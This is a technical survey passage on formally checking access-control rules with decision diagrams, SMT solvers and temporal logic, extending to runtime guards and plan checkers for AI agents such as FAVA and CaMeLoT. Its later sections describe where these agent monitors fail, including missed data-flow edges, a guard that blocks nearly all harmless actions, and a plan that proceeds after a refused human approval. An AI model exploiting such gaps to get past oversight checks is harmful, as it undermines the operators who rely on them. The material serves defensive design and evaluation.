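*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a tool for checking access rules written in XACML, an XML-based standard. According to the paper, Margrave translates the rules into a form of decision diagram, which it uses to answer queries. It can also compare two versions of a policy, even if nobody has written down any properties to check.

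The diagrams are *multi-terminal* BDDs, which can end in more than two values. Here the values are the policy's possible decisions: "permit", "deny" and "not applicable", which means that no rule matched. To compare two versions of a policy, the program combines their diagrams into one that ends in pairs of decisions, one from each version.

The earlier edit changed the "and" in R1 to an "or". If the variables are ordered `frozen`, `owns`, `small`, `approved`, the diagram for each version needs four tests. The combined diagram needs six and has four different end nodes, only one of which represents a change, from "not applicable" to "permit". Two paths lead to that node, one for an owner who asks for more than 500 and one for a stranger who asks for at most 500. Under default deny, the old rules blocked both refunds and the new ones permit them. The SAT solver needed three runs to find these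 two cases and rule out any others, whereas the combined diagram already contains both.

*The impact of adding TAs*, a Brown University tutorial for the tool, compares two versions of a university policy in which someone has added teaching assistants incorrectly. It reports that looking closely at the changes reveals most of the errors that checking formal properties had found. This is encouraging for companies that have never written such properties, but it is one example, chosen by the tool's developers, and a person still has to recognise which changes are wrong.

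Combining two diagrams with s and t nodes can produce one with up to s × t nodes, so combining three policies of 1,000 nodes each could require a billion nodes. In *A Rewriting System for the Assessment of XACML Policies Similarity*, Mejri and Yahyaoui (2016) describe EXAM, another tool that combines multi-terminal diagrams, as precise but very computationally intensive. They criticise Margrave because its results are hard to analyse for complex policies and it supports only two policy languages, but they give no measurements of how Margrave's running time grows.

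Mejri and Yahyaoui propose translating policies into algebraic expressions built from AND and exclusive-or, and simplifying them by fixed rules. One policy contains another if the corresponding implication simplifies to 1. The expressions can also grow exponentially. For example, an OR of twenty conditions multiplies out into 1,048,575 products.

One version of Margrave uses first-order logic, which can make statements about "every" or "some" object. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* list "value expressiveness over speed" among its principles, along with a preference for examples over proofs. An example of a newly permitted refund is often more useful to an engineer reviewing an edit than a proof that the old and new rules differ.

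### Nested forms for faster answers

*Knowledge compilation* means translating a formula once into a form that makes later questions fast to answer. One such form is DNNF, the nested form in which the parts of each AND share no conditions. Satisfiability is easy to check in DNNF because an OR is satisfiable if any of its parts is, and an AND is satisfiable if all of its parts are. The rule for AND fails on an ordinary formula like `frozen AND NOT frozen`, where each part is satisfiable but the whole is not. DNNF excludes this formula because both parts contain the condition `frozen`.

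This is not enough for counting, because the parts of an OR may overlap, and a program that added up their solutions would count some twice. *Deterministic* DNNF, or d-DNNF, also requires that no two parts of an OR can be true together. The refund policy in this form is

`NOT frozen AND (approved OR (NOT approved AND owns AND small))`

With approval, the values of `owns` and `small` make no difference, so there are four solutions. There is one more without approval, and adding these gives the five permitted cases. Darwiche and Marquis observe that, of the forms they compare, only those with this non-overlap property allow counting in polynomial time.

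DNNF also lets a program remove conditions efficiently, which is called *forgetting*. Suppose a company wants to tell customers which refunds are possible, with or without a supervisor's approval. It can forget `approved`, and the resulting formula is true whenever some value of `approved` leads to a permit. For the refund policy, this leaves `NOT frozen`. The same operation removes the names from a Tseitin encoding after a program has compiled it into DNNF. In a BDD, removing one condition is fast, but removing many can make the diagram exponentially larger.

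Compiling a rule set into one of these forms can be slow. De Colnet, Szeider and Zhang (2025) note in *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* that many functions have only exponentially large d-DNNFs. Some of these functions, such as systems of parity conditions, have solutions that are easy to count by other methods.

Compilation is feasible when the constraints are connected loosely enough. Their connections can be drawn as a graph that links each constraint to the conditions it mentions. The *treewidth* of this graph measures how far it is from being a tree. For CNF, the compilation time is exponential only in the treewidth and otherwise polynomial. De Colnet and colleagues extend this result to other constraints, such as parity and "at most two of these conditions". If the rules for different tools share no conditions, the treewidth of the whole rule set is the largest treewidth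 among the individual tools' rules. A company with twenty separate tools may therefore be able to compile its rules easily, even if there are hundreds of conditions in total.

### Comparing the forms

Darwiche and Marquis compare the forms by size and by which questions each makes easy to answer. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time in the size of the formula *in that form*, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless every NP problem has one. "BDD" means an ordered BDD.

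| | DNF | CNF | BDD | DNNF | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it permit anything? | fast | hard | fast | fast | fast |
| Does it permit everything? | hard | fast | fast | hard | fast |
| Does every permitted request satisfy a given clause? | fast | hard | fast | fast | fast |
| Are two rule sets equivalent? | hard | hard | fast | hard | open in 2002 |
| Does one contain the other? | hard | hard | fast if both use the same order | hard | hard |
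| How many requests does it permit? | hard | hard | fast | hard | fast |
| Can be exponentially larger than | CNF, BDD, DNNF, d-DNNF | DNF, BDD, DNNF, d-DNNF | DNF, CNF, DNNF, d-DNNF | CNF | CNF, and on a standard conjecture DNF and DNNF |

The third question in the table is about properties such as "every permitted refund is either small or approved". To check this one, a program sets `small` and `approved` to false in the policy's formula. The policy fails if the remaining formula is still satisfiable. This kind of check is quick with DNF, BDD and both kinds of DNNF, and it covers many useful safety properties.

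The CNF column describes plain CNF. A plain CNF permits everything only if every clause contains some condition and its negation, which a program can check one clause at a time. This test doesn't work after a Tseitin encoding, because the clauses that define the new names fail it whatever the policy is. The encoding keeps the formula short, but checking whether the policy permits everything then requires a solver.

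Darwiche and Marquis showed that some short CNFs have no short DNNF, but their proof assumed a widely believed conjecture. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* later proved it without that assumption. Its formulas come from networks in which each point has few links but every large group of points is well connected to the rest. Each point stands for a condition, and each link becomes a clause that requires at least one of the two conditions it connects to be true.

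The result also implies that some short lists of permit rules have huge BDDs in every variable order. Negating one of these CNFs turns each clause into a permit rule with two negated conditions. If the resulting list had a small BDD, swapping "permit" and "deny" at its leaves would give a small BDD for the CNF. A BDD converts into a DNNF of similar size, so the CNF would also have a small DNNF, which contradicts the theorem.

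### Choosing a form

No form in the table is both the smallest and the fastest for every question. BDDs make all six questions fast, but they can be exponentially larger than each of the other forms. Plain DNNF is never exponentially larger than a DNF or a BDD, but it makes only two of them fast. Darwiche and Marquis recommend listing the questions and operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact form that supports all of them in polynomial time.

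Compilation is rarely worth the effort for a single check of an edit. The engineer can encode `new AND NOT old` with one-directional definitions and run a SAT solver once. If she wants a list of all the changes, she can convert the query to negation normal form first or, if the diagrams stay small, combine two BDDs. If she wants to know how many cases the edit adds, she needs full Tseitin definitions and a model counter. Many model counters compile the formula into d-DNNF.

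Compilation is worthwhile when users ask many questions about the same rules. Suppose compiling a rule set takes ten minutes and each question then takes one millisecond, whereas a solver would take 100 milliseconds per question. Compilation saves time after about 6,060 questions. A support team that explores hypothetical cases all day could reach that number within a week, but if someone edits the rules every morning, the program has to recompile them each time and may never save time overall.

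In either case, people should continue to write and review the rules in a language such as Cedar. Darwiche and Marquis note that the most powerful compiled forms are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly. The company should regenerate the compiled version from the rules after every edit to them, and never change it by hand.

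## Checking permission rules with SMT solvers

A SAT solver treats `amount <= 500` and `amount <= 1000` as unrelated true/false variables, so an engineer has to add a clause stating that the first implies the second. Ten limits on a single amount need only nine such clauses, but conditions that compare several values are harder to handle. For example, if the refund is at most the price, and the price is at most the customer's credit limit, then the refund is at most the credit limit. The engineer would have to foresee every chain of this kind. Strings and groups need extra clauses too, for example to state that an email address can't end in both `@shop.com` and `@mail.com`, or that anyone in a team also belongs to the department above it.

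An SMT solver works out these facts itself. It combines a SAT solver, called the *core*, with several *theory solvers*, each of which handles one kind of value, such as numbers, strings or sets. Suppose the company wants every refund of 1,000 or more to have a supervisor's approval. A violation would satisfy `refund_ok AND amount >= 1000 AND NOT approved`, and the solver searches for one like this:

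1. The core treats each comparison as a yes-or-no variable and looks for a solution. It finds one in which the caller owns the order, `amount <= 500` and `amount >= 1000` are both true, and `approved` and `frozen` are false.
2. The core passes the comparisons to the theory solvers. The string solver accepts that the caller and the owner have the same name, but the arithmetic solver finds that no number is both at most 500 and at least 1,000.
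3. The arithmetic solver reports those two comparisons as the conflict, and the core adds a clause that rules out the pair.
4. The core searches again and finds no solution, so the property holds.

The engineer would otherwise have written the clause in step 3 by hand. The solver adds such clauses only when they come up during the search.

### The refund rules as a query

Most SMT solvers accept a common input language, SMT-LIB, in which each operator comes before its arguments. R1 to R3 and the property about large refunds look like this:

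```
(declare-const caller String)
(declare-const owner String)
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const approved Bool)
(declare-const frozen Bool)

(define-fun refund_ok () Bool
  (and (or (and (= caller owner) (<= amount 500)) approved)
       (not frozen)))

(assert refund_ok)
(assert (>= amount 1000))
(assert (not approved))
(check-sat)
```

Each `assert` adds a condition, and `check-sat` starts the search. The answer is `unsat`, which covers every whole number and every pair of names.

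To check whether strangers can get refunds, the engineer replaces the last two assertions with `(assert (not (= caller owner)))`. The solver now returns `sat`, and `(get-model)` prints values such as `caller` "A", `owner` "B", `amount` 0, `approved` true and `frozen` false. The gap is in R2, which has no condition on ownership.

The solver could also have returned an amount of −50, because the query declares `amount` only as an integer. R1 doesn't exclude −50 either, since −50 is at most 500. If the payment tool rejects negative refunds, the engineer adds `(assert (> amount 0))` so that the query matches the real inputs. If the tool treats a negative refund as a charge, the rules are missing a condition.

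### Cedar's symbolic compiler

Writing such queries by hand invites mistakes, so Cedar has a *symbolic compiler* that produces them from the rules. Cutler and colleagues describe how it works. For the refund agent, it would start from a schema like this:

```
entity Team, User in [Team];
entity Account { frozen: Bool };
entity Order { owner: User, account: Account };
action issue_refund appliesTo {
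  principal: [User], resource: [Order],
  context: { amount: Long, supervisor_approved: Bool } };
```

The compiler can translate only well-typed rules, so it first calls Cedar's typechecker. It then maps each Cedar type to an SMT type. Integers become 64-bit numbers, an entity becomes an identifier with a type, and a record becomes a structure with one field per attribute. Sets use a theory that the solver cvc5 supports but the SMT-LIB standard does not include, so not every solver can run these queries.

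**The request and the stored data.** The compiler represents the unknown request by three symbolic constants, `principal`, `resource` and `context`, and the application's data by *uninterpreted functions*. The solver may choose any outputs for these functions, as long as equal inputs give equal outputs. For example, `orderAttrs` maps each order to its attributes, and `userInTeam` maps each user to the set of teams above her. The functions stand for every possible database, of any size, that fits the schema.

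**The rules.** Slightly simplified, the conditions of R1, R2 and R3 become:

```
(and (= (owner (orderAttrs resource)) principal)
     (<= (amount context) 500))
(supervisor_approved context)
(frozen (accountAttrs (account (orderAttrs resource))))
```

The real output also records whether evaluating a condition fails, for example because a sum is too large for 64 bits. Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation fails, so the query counts a rule as matching only if it evaluates to true without an error.

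The compiler combines these conditions under default deny and deny-overrides. It handles each action separately, so the query about refunds omits rules about email.

To compare two rule sets, the tool sends the solver a query such as `new AND NOT old`. It converts any solution back into a concrete request and the stored data that goes with it.

*AutoCedar* (2026) points out that an engineer can write many properties as Cedar rules, so this comparison can check them too. To check that no frozen account gets a refund, she writes a reference rule that permits every refund unless the account is frozen. The property holds if the reference rule permits everything that the real rules permit.

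In Cedar's data, no group can be its own ancestor, and anyone in a group also belongs to the groups above it. Without these constraints, the solver can place group A inside group B and group B inside group A, and report a violation that could never occur. Stating the constraints with "for all groups" makes the problem undecidable, which in practice means timeouts or the answer "unknown".

The compiler avoids this by adding the facts only for the entity expressions in the query, such as `principal` or `Team::"support"`. A query with ten such expressions has at most 100 ordered pairs, and the compiler adds constraints only for pairs whose types can be connected. This is enough because the rules can't test any other part of the hierarchy.

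### Sound, complete and decidable

These checks are *sound* if an unsatisfiable query guarantees that the property holds for every well-formed request and database. An unsound check can miss violations. They are *complete* if a satisfiable query guarantees that some well-formed request and database violate the property. An incomplete check can raise false alarms. The queries are *decidable* if some procedure answers every one of them correctly in finite time.

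This combination is possible because Cedar has no general loops, user-defined recursion or tests on every element of a set. Its type system doesn't accept a record with extra attributes in place of one without them, so each Cedar type corresponds to exactly one SMT type. Cutler and colleagues note that equivalence is undecidable for Datalog, the basis of Rego, so no tool could offer the same guarantee for every Rego policy.

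String constraints are often hard for SMT solvers. It has been an open question for decades whether any procedure could decide every query if rules could join strings and compare their lengths. Cedar rules can only test whether two strings are equal or whether a string matches a fixed pattern with wildcards. A finite automaton can recognise the strings that match such a pattern, so the search can always end, although a query with many patterns may take exponentially long. Because of this restriction, a Cedar rule can't extract the domain from an email address and compare it with the customer's company, so the application has to extract the domain first.

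Decidability does not bound the running time either, so a solver can still time out on a decidable query.

### What the Lean proof covers

By 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were working on a machine-checked proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the released compiler is written in Lean and comes with such proofs. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists at least six proof checkers that accept the entire Cedar development, so trust in the proofs doesn't depend on a single checker. Proof matters here because, as Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert*, encoding mistakes are easy to make and hard to find by testing. SymCert is a framework for building further analyses of Cedar rules with their own proofs.

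According to Cedar's documentation, the theorems cover only data in which the group hierarchy is well-formed and every entity the data refers to is present. The second condition matters for R3. Suppose an order refers to an account that the application failed to load. Evaluating `resource.account.frozen` then causes an error, so Cedar ignores R3, and R1 permits a small refund to the owner even if the account is frozen. The proof that frozen accounts get no refunds is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this request.

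Cedar's response lists any rules that caused errors during evaluation, so the enforcement point can block a refund whenever that list isn't empty. Alternatively, a rule writer can add `!resource.account.frozen` to each permit rule, where the same error would disable the permit instead of the denial.

The proofs also concern Lean code, while applications normally run Cedar's Rust engine, because Rust is better suited to production software. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team checks that the two versions agree. Every day, a program runs millions of random inputs through both and compares the results. This found ten bugs in the authoriser and validator, and tests of other properties found eleven more, including six in the code that reads and prints rules. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) instead generates the enforcement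 code from the specification and proves that the two correspond, so it doesn't rely on tests for this link. Its rule language is narrower than Cedar's, and it says both approaches move trust elsewhere without eliminating it.

The soundness theorem applies if the query really is unsatisfiable, but a bug in the solver could make it report `unsat` when a solution exists. The engineer can easily catch a false `sat` by running the reported request through the Cedar engine, but a false `unsat` gives her no request to test. For important checks, she can run a second solver or, if the solver supports it, have it produce a proof that a separate program can check.

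### How long the checks take

To evaluate the compiler, Cutler and colleagues rewrote the rules of three example applications, modelled on GitHub, Google Drive and a to-do list. They split each rule that covered a list of actions into one rule per action, then used the solver to check whether the result was equivalent to the original rules.

The rewrite is correct only because none of the listed actions has other actions grouped under it. In a second test, the team added an action to the schema under one of the listed actions. Only the original rule covers the new action, so the two versions are no longer equivalent, even though no rule changed. Engineers should therefore repeat their checks when the schema changes as well as when the rules do.

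Over 50 runs, the median time to encode and solve was about 45 to 120 milliseconds for the correct versions and about 55 to 134 for the faulty ones. The faulty versions took longer mainly because the extra action needed its own solver call. These times are short enough to run a check on every edit. But the applications are small and the test covers only one kind of question, so the results are weak evidence of how long checks would take on rule sets with thousands of rules.

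### Zelkova and large-scale use

Zelkova, an older system that AWS researchers described in 2018, has been used at scale. It translates the access policies of AWS's cloud customers into SMT queries, which, according to AWS, mix numbers, strings, regular expressions, dates and IP addresses. Zelkova supports features that warn customers when stored data is open to the public. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes a later feature in which a company lists permissions that its developers must never grant. A policy that grants one of them fails the check before deployment.

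By 2022, AWS was generating about a billion SMT queries a day for access management. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives a more recent figure of about a billion calls a day to the cvc5 solver alone. That count includes calls from other products, such as a tool that checks text against company policies, so the two figures don't show how Zelkova's use has changed. In June 2025, AWS extended its policy analysis with a feature that evaluates several policies together to find out which people inside an organisation can reach critical data (Patel and Ivanou, *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer internal access*).

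The high query volume shows that many practical queries are fast enough, but it doesn't show how often the answers were right or useful. Solver speed is still a concern at this scale. *Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote*, from Amazon Science, explains that Zelkova's developers kept CVC4 when they added its successor, cvc5, because users might notice if some queries took twice as long. This kind of solver *portfolio* runs several solvers on the same query and can use the first answer, which reduces timeouts but does not rule them out.

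### Cedar Analysis and AgentCore

AWS has released Cedar's compiler as open source, along with Cedar Analysis, a command-line tool that uses it. The tool can check one rule set for faults or compare two. In a comparison, it reports for each action whether the new rules are equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable.

In AWS's example, a photo application has a rule that lets people view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits this rule into two permits, one for owners and one for image files, and adds a deny rule for private photos. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive than the original. The deny rule overrides both permits, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the permit for image files makes the new rules equivalent to the original.

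The tool checks for faults that include "shadowed" permits, which allow only requests that another permit already allows. Going by that description, it would miss a permit that is redundant only because several others cover it in combination. AWS presents the tool as a reference implementation and encourages developers to build more thorough ones.

For AI agents, AWS uses the same analysis in Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its gateway for tool calls. AWS says the gateway's software generates a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, and that when someone writes a rule, the analysis checks whether it permits everything, denies everything or contains an impossible condition. In AWS's example, a rule permits a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer has platinum status. Every order satisfies one of the first two conditions, so the rule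 doesn't restrict the discount at all.

When someone attaches rules to a gateway, the analysis examines the whole set. If it finds an error, such as a permit rule that a deny rule completely cancels, the attachment fails with a description of the problem, and the faulty rules never take effect.

AWS gives no figures on how many faults these checks catch, how often they block rules that their authors intended, or how long they take. The checks can cover only the facts that reach the gateway, which in AWS's examples are the login token, the tool's arguments and the time. R3 needs an account's current status, so the company would have to supply that status to the gateway before any check there could establish anything about frozen accounts.

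### FAVA

Cedar Analysis runs before deployment, whereas *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver while the agent is running. A language model first extracts the relevant data, actions and restrictions from the task description. Ordinary code then turns these into a *permission graph*, which shows how data could move from sources, through tools, to destinations. The system adds the agent's actual calls to the graph as they happen, and runs the solver before each call that has an effect.

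Suppose the refund agent has read a confidential record and now wants to email an outside address. The graph has a node for each call and an edge for the data that passes between them. The query has two kinds of yes-or-no variables. One records whether a label such as "confidential" has reached a node, and the other whether a node has a permission such as "send externally". The solver receives these constraints:

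- The record's node has the label "confidential".
- A label passes along every data edge unless a trusted function, such as one that redacts text, removes it.
- The email's node must have the permission "send externally", because the call needs it.
- No node may have both the label and the permission.

They can't all hold, so FAVA blocks the email and reports the path the data took. Here `sat` means the call may go ahead and `unsat` means it would break a rule, which is the opposite of Cedar's checks. R4 blocks every external email after the agent has read a confidential record, but with this query FAVA blocks the email only if the graph shows data passing from the record to the message.

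Under the soundness statement, any set of permissions the solver approves satisfies all the encoded rules, given a valid finite graph and a fixed translation of the policy. This assumes that every call with an effect goes through the gateway and that tools never do more than their permissions allow. It also depends on a correct graph. If the language model misses a restriction or the graph lacks an edge, the solver can approve a harmful call even when it works correctly. In one test case, the model missed a project's requirements for testing and exporting code, and FAVA allowed the action.

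Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases from four sets and counted how often it correctly allowed or blocked the action. Their published counts also give the score of a guard that blocks everything:

| Test set | Cases | FAVA | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 217 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 359 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 35 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 190 | 100% | 60.0% |
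| All | 801 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On the two largest sets, FAVA allowed only 3 of the 72 harmless actions, no better than a guard that would make the agent useless. This is partly because FAVA blocks an action even when the solver finds no violation, if the language model has marked the task as sensitive or ambiguous.

The perfect scores on the other two sets are also weak evidence. A prompt-only guard scored 100% on the public cases too, and the team's reimplementations of two other systems did the same on the traces. The traces come with labelled evidence of the violations, so FAVA didn't have to discover them.

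The solver took a median of 0.845 milliseconds over 607 checks, but 521 of those checks involved graphs with only one or two nodes, and none had more than ten. The initial extraction was much slower, averaging 18.9 seconds. Replacing the solver with a rule that looked at each step separately lowered the score on OctoBench to 25.8%, which shows the value of following data across several steps. A simple search through the graph could trace the same labels, though, so the result doesn't show that an SMT solver is necessary.

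### Adding rules after a check

A property proved for a set of rules may no longer hold after someone adds a rule. Rerunning every check is practical if each takes a tenth of a second, but less practical if the rule set is large or several teams edit it independently.

In *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, Gheorghiu (2026) treats a policy as a set of rules for deriving statements, such as "Alice may review this paper". He looks for *robust* properties, which hold in the policy and in every extension of it, including extensions that settle open decisions such as who will chair a conference.

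Prohibitions need a special definition of robustness. Even if no current rule lets authors review their own papers, a later rule could allow it. Gheorghiu counts a prohibition as robust only if any extension that breaks it also makes every statement derivable, so that the policy no longer distinguishes between allowed and forbidden. He proves that a property is robust exactly when a search in a small logic-programming language finds a proof of it. He calls the procedure decidable, but this theorem does not show that every search ends, and he has not yet implemented the procedure.

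The theory assumes that adding rules never makes a derivable statement underivable. This assumption fails for final decisions under deny-overrides. With R1 alone, the owner of a frozen account can get a refund of 320, but adding R3 removes that permission.

Deny-overrides does, however, give a simple test for robust prohibitions. A later permit rule can never override an existing deny rule, so a prohibition survives every addition if it follows from the deny rules alone. To test this, the engineer checks whether `NOT D AND violation` is unsatisfiable, where `D` is the OR of all deny conditions:

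- For "no frozen account gets a refund", the query is `NOT frozen AND frozen`. It is unsatisfiable, so the property survives any new rule, provided that nobody removes or weakens R3.
- For "every refund of 1,000 or more has approval", the query is `NOT frozen AND amount >= 1000 AND NOT approved`. It is satisfiable. The property holds today only because no permit rule covers such refunds, and a new rule that gives gold customers up to 2,000 without approval would break it.

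The company can protect the second property by adding a deny rule for refunds of 1,000 or more without approval. Otherwise, for each new permit rule `r`, the engineer has to check whether `r AND NOT D AND violation` is satisfiable. She doesn't need to recheck the old permits. A new deny rule can't break a prohibition, but it can block a request that must get through, such as the owner's refund of 320, so she has to recheck those requests whenever someone adds a deny rule.

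## Checking rules about sequences of actions

Suppose the refund agent asks to email the same message to the same outside partner in two sessions. In the first session, it has only looked up opening hours. In the second, it has read a confidential record, and no human has approved anything since. R4 permits the first email and denies the second. Because the two calls are identical, a program can't check R4 from the call alone and has to keep track of earlier events.

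Written policies for agents contain many such rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turned the policies of three agent benchmarks into 98 formal rules, 33 of them for a retail customer-service agent. Six of the 33 are in a category whose example requires the user to authenticate before the agent changes any data. Another sixteen are in categories whose examples require the agent to look up an order, a product or the user's profile first. By this rough count, two-thirds of the retail rules depend on an earlier call.

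Some of these rules could become single-call rules if the enforcement point looked up the facts itself. For example, it could look up who owns an order in the database, whether or not the agent has checked. This wouldn't work for a rule that depends on whether the agent has read something confidential since the last approval, because customer databases don't record that.

### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes runs, which are sequences of steps. Here each step is one tool call or one human approval. LTL adds these operators to AND, OR and NOT:

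- `always p` holds at a step if `p` holds there and at every later step.
- `eventually p` holds if `p` holds there or at some later step.
- `next p` holds if `p` holds at the following step.
- `p until q` holds if `q` holds there or at some later step, and `p` holds at every step before that.

LTL formulas normally describe endless runs, so a finished session counts as repeating an idle step forever. With `->` for "if … then", a first attempt at R4 is

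`always (read_conf -> next (NOT ext_email until approve))`

This is too strict. `until` requires the approval to come eventually, so the agent would break the rule by reading a confidential record and then ending the session without emailing anyone. R4 needs *weak until*, which also holds if `q` never happens and `p` holds forever:

`always (read_conf -> next (NOT ext_email weak_until approve))`

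This formula would mean the same without `next`, because a read and an email are never the same step. But a rule that forbids something only in the next call needs the operator.

R4 is a *safety* property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite step. "Every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed" is a *liveness* property. No unfinished session violates it, because the agent could still close the ticket. An enforcement point can block the email that would break R4, but it can't make the agent close a ticket by blocking a call.

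### From a formula to a monitor

The one-bit monitor for R4 has two live states, *clear* and *exposed*. An external email sent in *exposed* would move it to a third state, *violated*, but the enforcement point blocks the email.

Suppose the company has twenty independent rules like R4, each for a different kind of record with its own approval. A tool that combines them into one state machine needs a state for every combination, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 live states, and each additional rule doubles that number. An enforcement point that keeps the monitors separate stores 20 bits and updates each of them after every call.

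Translating a single formula into a state machine, or *automaton*, can also produce a number of states that is exponential in the formula's length. This can happen even if the automaton is *nondeterministic*, meaning that the same action can lead to more than one next state. A monitor must determine the next state from the actions so far, so it needs a deterministic automaton, and the number of states can then be doubly exponential.

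For example, suppose every call carries n yes-or-no labels, and the agent ends each session by filing a report with labels of its own. The rule is that some earlier call must have had exactly the same labels as the report:

`eventually (NOT report AND (b1 <-> eventually (report AND b1)) AND ... AND (bn <-> eventually (report AND bn)))`

The sign `<->` means "exactly when", and each extra label adds one short part to the formula. With n labels, a nondeterministic automaton needs about 2ⁿ states, because it can guess which call will match and store only that call's labels. A monitor has to store every combination of labels that has occurred so far, because the report could match any of them. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and any subset of them may have occurred, so the monitor needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. With five labels, that is 2³² = 4,294,967,296 states.

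Here too, the monitor can store one bit for each of the 32 combinations and set it when that combination occurs. With twenty labels, it would need 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes, which is still practical.

### Model checking

A monitor reads one run, whereas a model checker examines every run that a model allows. The model consists of states, such as the values of the monitor bits, and the possible steps between them. The simplest way to check a safety property is to visit every state reachable from the initial state and report the path to any violation found. With twenty bits, this can mean visiting more than a million states one at a time.

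*Symbolic* model checking represents sets of states as formulas, which a program can store as binary decision diagrams. For the twenty rules, it starts with the formula "all twenty bits are off". Each round adds the states reachable with one more call. A call can turn on at most one bit, so after *n* rounds the formula is "at most *n* bits are on". After ten rounds, the formula covers 616,666 states, but its diagram has only 112 nodes. After twenty rounds, it covers every combination of bits, so the next round adds nothing and the search ends. In less regular models, the diagrams can become too large to store.

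*Bounded* model checking avoids such diagrams by giving a solver one query about all runs of up to k steps. The query has a separate copy of each variable for each step, and formulas that connect each copy to the next:

```
exposed_0     = false
exposed_(i+1) = read_i OR (exposed_i AND NOT approve_i)
```

The engineer also encodes the enforcement point's logic, so that `email_i` can be true only if it would allow that email. The solver then searches for values that make `email_i AND exposed_i` true at some step. Any solution describes a complete run that breaks R4.

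If there is no solution, R4 holds for runs of up to k steps, but it may fail in longer ones. Suppose the enforcement point searches its log of the previous 50 calls for a confidential read instead of storing the bit. A check of all runs of up to 51 steps finds no violation, but a 52-step run breaks the rule if it consists of a confidential read followed by 50 harmless calls and an external email.

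An engineer can cover runs of any length with *induction*. If the enforcement point stores a bit, she proves that the bit is correct at the start and that no step makes a correct bit incorrect. Each proof covers at most one step, but together they show that the bit is always correct. The second proof fails for the version with the log, because a confidential read can drop out of the last 50 calls.

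*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies a bounded check to *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts for an agent. Each skill declares its capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. The method analyses the scripts for undeclared effects and has the software around the model reject undeclared calls. The bounded check then searches sessions up to a fixed length for one in which something changes in the world without a matching approved entry in the audit log. For longer sessions, the method relies on the software to make a similar check while the agent runs.

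In the one worked example, the script analysis finds an undeclared write to a cache folder. After the operator declares it, the SMT solver Z3 reports no violation in sessions of up to 100 calls. However, the software Metere released for this step uses no solver and tries the possible sequences one by one. It can't repeat that check, because the example's three capabilities and one symbol for everything undeclared give 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 calls, which is more than 10⁶⁰. The released software's script analysis searches for text patterns, which is weaker than the analysis the paper's soundness proof assumes. The other evidence is 53 unit tests, which show that the code behaves as expected on chosen inputs, but not that it catches faults in skills people actually use.

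### CaMeLoT

Model checking needs a model of what the agent might do. CaMeL, an agent design from Google DeepMind, provides one because its agent writes a complete plan as a short program before it acts. One language model writes the program from the user's request alone. Another, which cannot call tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy.

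Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program runs. For the refund agent, the plan might be:

```
record = read_record("A-17")
text = ask_reader_model("Summarise this record", record)
send_email("partner@example.org", text)
```

CaMeLoT turns each statement in a plan into a state, labeled with the tool called and the origin of the arguments. In the resulting model, a branch can go either way, and a loop can repeat or end at any point. The symbolic model checker nuXmv checks the rules on every path. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it, and CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the planning model so it can repair the plan. CaMeLoT repeats this process until a plan passes or it reaches the repair limit.

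The rules are in *computation tree logic* (CTL), which can refer to all possible futures or to some possible future. In CTL, `AG p` means that `p` holds at every step of every path, and `E[p U q]` means that `p until q` holds on at least one path. R4 becomes

`AG(read_conf -> NOT E[NOT approve U ext_email])`

In words, no path goes from a confidential read to an external email without an approval in between. The plan above fails if record A-17 is confidential. That information isn't in the plan, so a cautious checker has to assume the record is confidential.

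CTL can also require that something remains possible. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a new password if the transaction history looks suspicious. The extracted rule requires that after the agent reads the history, some path still leads to a password change. LTL can't express this, because an LTL formula applies to each run separately.

In the first experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues rewrote CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, and could fully reproduce 22 of 28. They then ran 97 ordinary tasks, without any attacks, through both CaMeL and CaMeLoT. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. On the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times. In nine cases, the plan succeeded only under CaMeLoT, mostly because CaMeL also checks facts available only at run time, such as who can read a file. The other seven, out of 49 tasks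 that succeeded under CaMeL, failed under CaMeLoT. The experiment measures how often the two systems agree and provides little evidence about protection against attacks.

The second experiment used seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. The team wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe versions of it, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and rejected all seven unsafe ones, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only one. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that a language model had written. The team chose most of these rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the comparison shows a difference in what the systems can check but not how often that difference matters.

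Two of the seven rules do not quite match their descriptions. "Confirm host before isolation" uses the strong `until`, so it also rejects a plan that neither confirms nor isolates a computer. "Human approval before strong action" tests only whether the plan has called the tool that requests approval. The safe plan makes that call, does not check the result and isolates the computer in the next line, even if a person refuses, unless the tool stops the plan.

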